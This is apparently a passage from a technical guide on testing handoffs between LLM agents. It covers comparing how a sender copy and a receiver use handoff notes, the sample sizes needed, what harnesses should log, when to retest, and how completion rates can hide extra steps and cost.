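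| Reader | Actual note | Perfect note | Loss from the actual note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the sender | 70% | 80% | 10 points |
| Real receiver | 60% | 78% | 18 points |

The actual note costs even the sender's copy 10 points, so the note is poor. It costs the receiver 18. The difference,

$$(78-60)-(80-70)=8\ \text{points},$$

points to misreading, since the receiver does nearly as well as the copy when the note leaves nothing open. The copy presumably fills some gaps in the actual note as the sender would have expected, and the receiver fills them differently.

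This conclusion holds only if both readers would benefit equally from a perfect note when neither misread anything, which may not be true. A receiver that can't open the client's ticket guide depends more on the note than a copy that can, and a weaker model may be worse at recovering missing facts from the files. Either difference would increase the loss without any misreading. The logs can help distinguish these causes. If the receiver repeatedly guessed the same wrong meaning, misreading is the better explanation. If it searched for the fact and didn't find it, the note or the receiver's access is at fault.

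The 8 points could come from the receiver's settings instead of its training. Adding a third reader, the sender's model under the receiver's settings, would separate the two. In the migration, that reader would be A's model without the ticket guide in its system prompt. If it also started with ticket 212, B's different training would not be needed to explain the mistake.

The person who writes a perfect note needs the full record and should know how the job ended, including which facts turned out to matter. The note must be clearly worded as well as complete, since some of Liu's complete notes failed because of their wording. It is good enough when a copy of the sender does as well with the note as the sender does with its full record.

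The test also needs more data than the simple replay, because it compares two differences. With 200 separate episodes in each of the four cells, the 8 points could easily be chance, because their margin of error would be about ±12. Reducing the margin to ±8 would take about 470 episodes per cell, though using the same episodes in all four cells should lower that number. A team with only 50 usable handoffs will learn more by reading the ones that failed.

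### What to log and when to test again

None of these tests is possible unless the harness has saved the right material at the time of the handoff.

| What to save | What it is for |
|---|---|
| The exact text that the receiver's model got, after any filtering by the framework | To see whether a detail arrived. The sender's note alone can't settle this. |
| The sender's full record, with times | To see whether the sender had the detail, and when |
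| A snapshot of the files and data at the handoff | To replay the handoff from the same state |
| The model version, harness version and settings on each side | To tell which change came before a rise in failures |
| Every document and log entry that the receiver opened | To see whether it looked for missing facts or guessed |
| The receiver's steps, tokens and time | To measure extra work |
| The result for each requirement | To see which ones fail, even in work that looks nearly right |

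In the migration, an investigator could search the text that B's model received for "finance" and check whether request.md was among the documents B opened. These logs contain whatever the agents handled, including customers' data, so they need the same access limits as the original systems.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) recommends retesting any agent after a software update, since even a new model version can fundamentally change how a group of agents behaves. The same reasoning applies to a new system prompt, tool or permission, and to a framework update that changes what the receiver gets by default. Operators should also retest when something outside the system changes, for example if the client reverses its priority scale.

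If only the receiving agent has changed, testers can reuse the stored handoff notes because they are still realistic. If the sender has changed, it has to write new notes from the old records, because the new version may leave out different things. Replaying a small, fixed set of handoffs every week can also reveal a change that the provider didn't announce.

### Work that gets done at a higher price

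A completion rate can stay the same while the handoff gets worse, because a capable receiver often makes up for a bad note by redoing the work. In KC and Budathoki's tests, for example, Gemma solved almost as many tasks with only the files as with a free-form summary, but it needed about 50% more events.

The extra effort can mean more steps or more expensive ones. Ganz and colleagues found both in their Claude handoffs and in handoffs between two GPT agents, Sol and Luna. With only Sol's files, Luna needed twice as many steps as with Sol's summary. With Luna's full record, Sol needed about as many steps as with a summary, but each step cost 1.6 times as much.

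Even the total cost can fail to reflect extra steps. A task passed from Sol to Luna cost the same on average with the files as with the summary, because Luna's extra steps are so cheap. A user waiting for the answer would still have noticed the delay, so developers should record steps and elapsed time as well as cost.

The result of a handoff test also depends on how success is defined. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) scored each task on several criteria and counted how many tasks met all of them. With a structured account of the work so far, GPT-5.4 averaged 92.76 out of 100, but only 52.1% of its tasks met every criterion. For Kimi, adding this account lowered the average by 3.33 points but raised the number of tasks that met every criterion by 67. A developer who looked only at Kimi's average would have rejected a handoff format that increased the number of fully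 correct tasks.

The stricter count is better for a migration, since a database with only 11 of 12 months copied is not acceptable, but it still can't detect wasted effort. Suppose B finishes the migration correctly, but only after trying to copy the payments in one pass, losing the connection and working out the batch method for itself. The result meets every requirement, and the failed attempt shows up only when B's commands are compared with A's log. Some repeated commands are useful, however, such as a recount of March that A requested in its note as a check.
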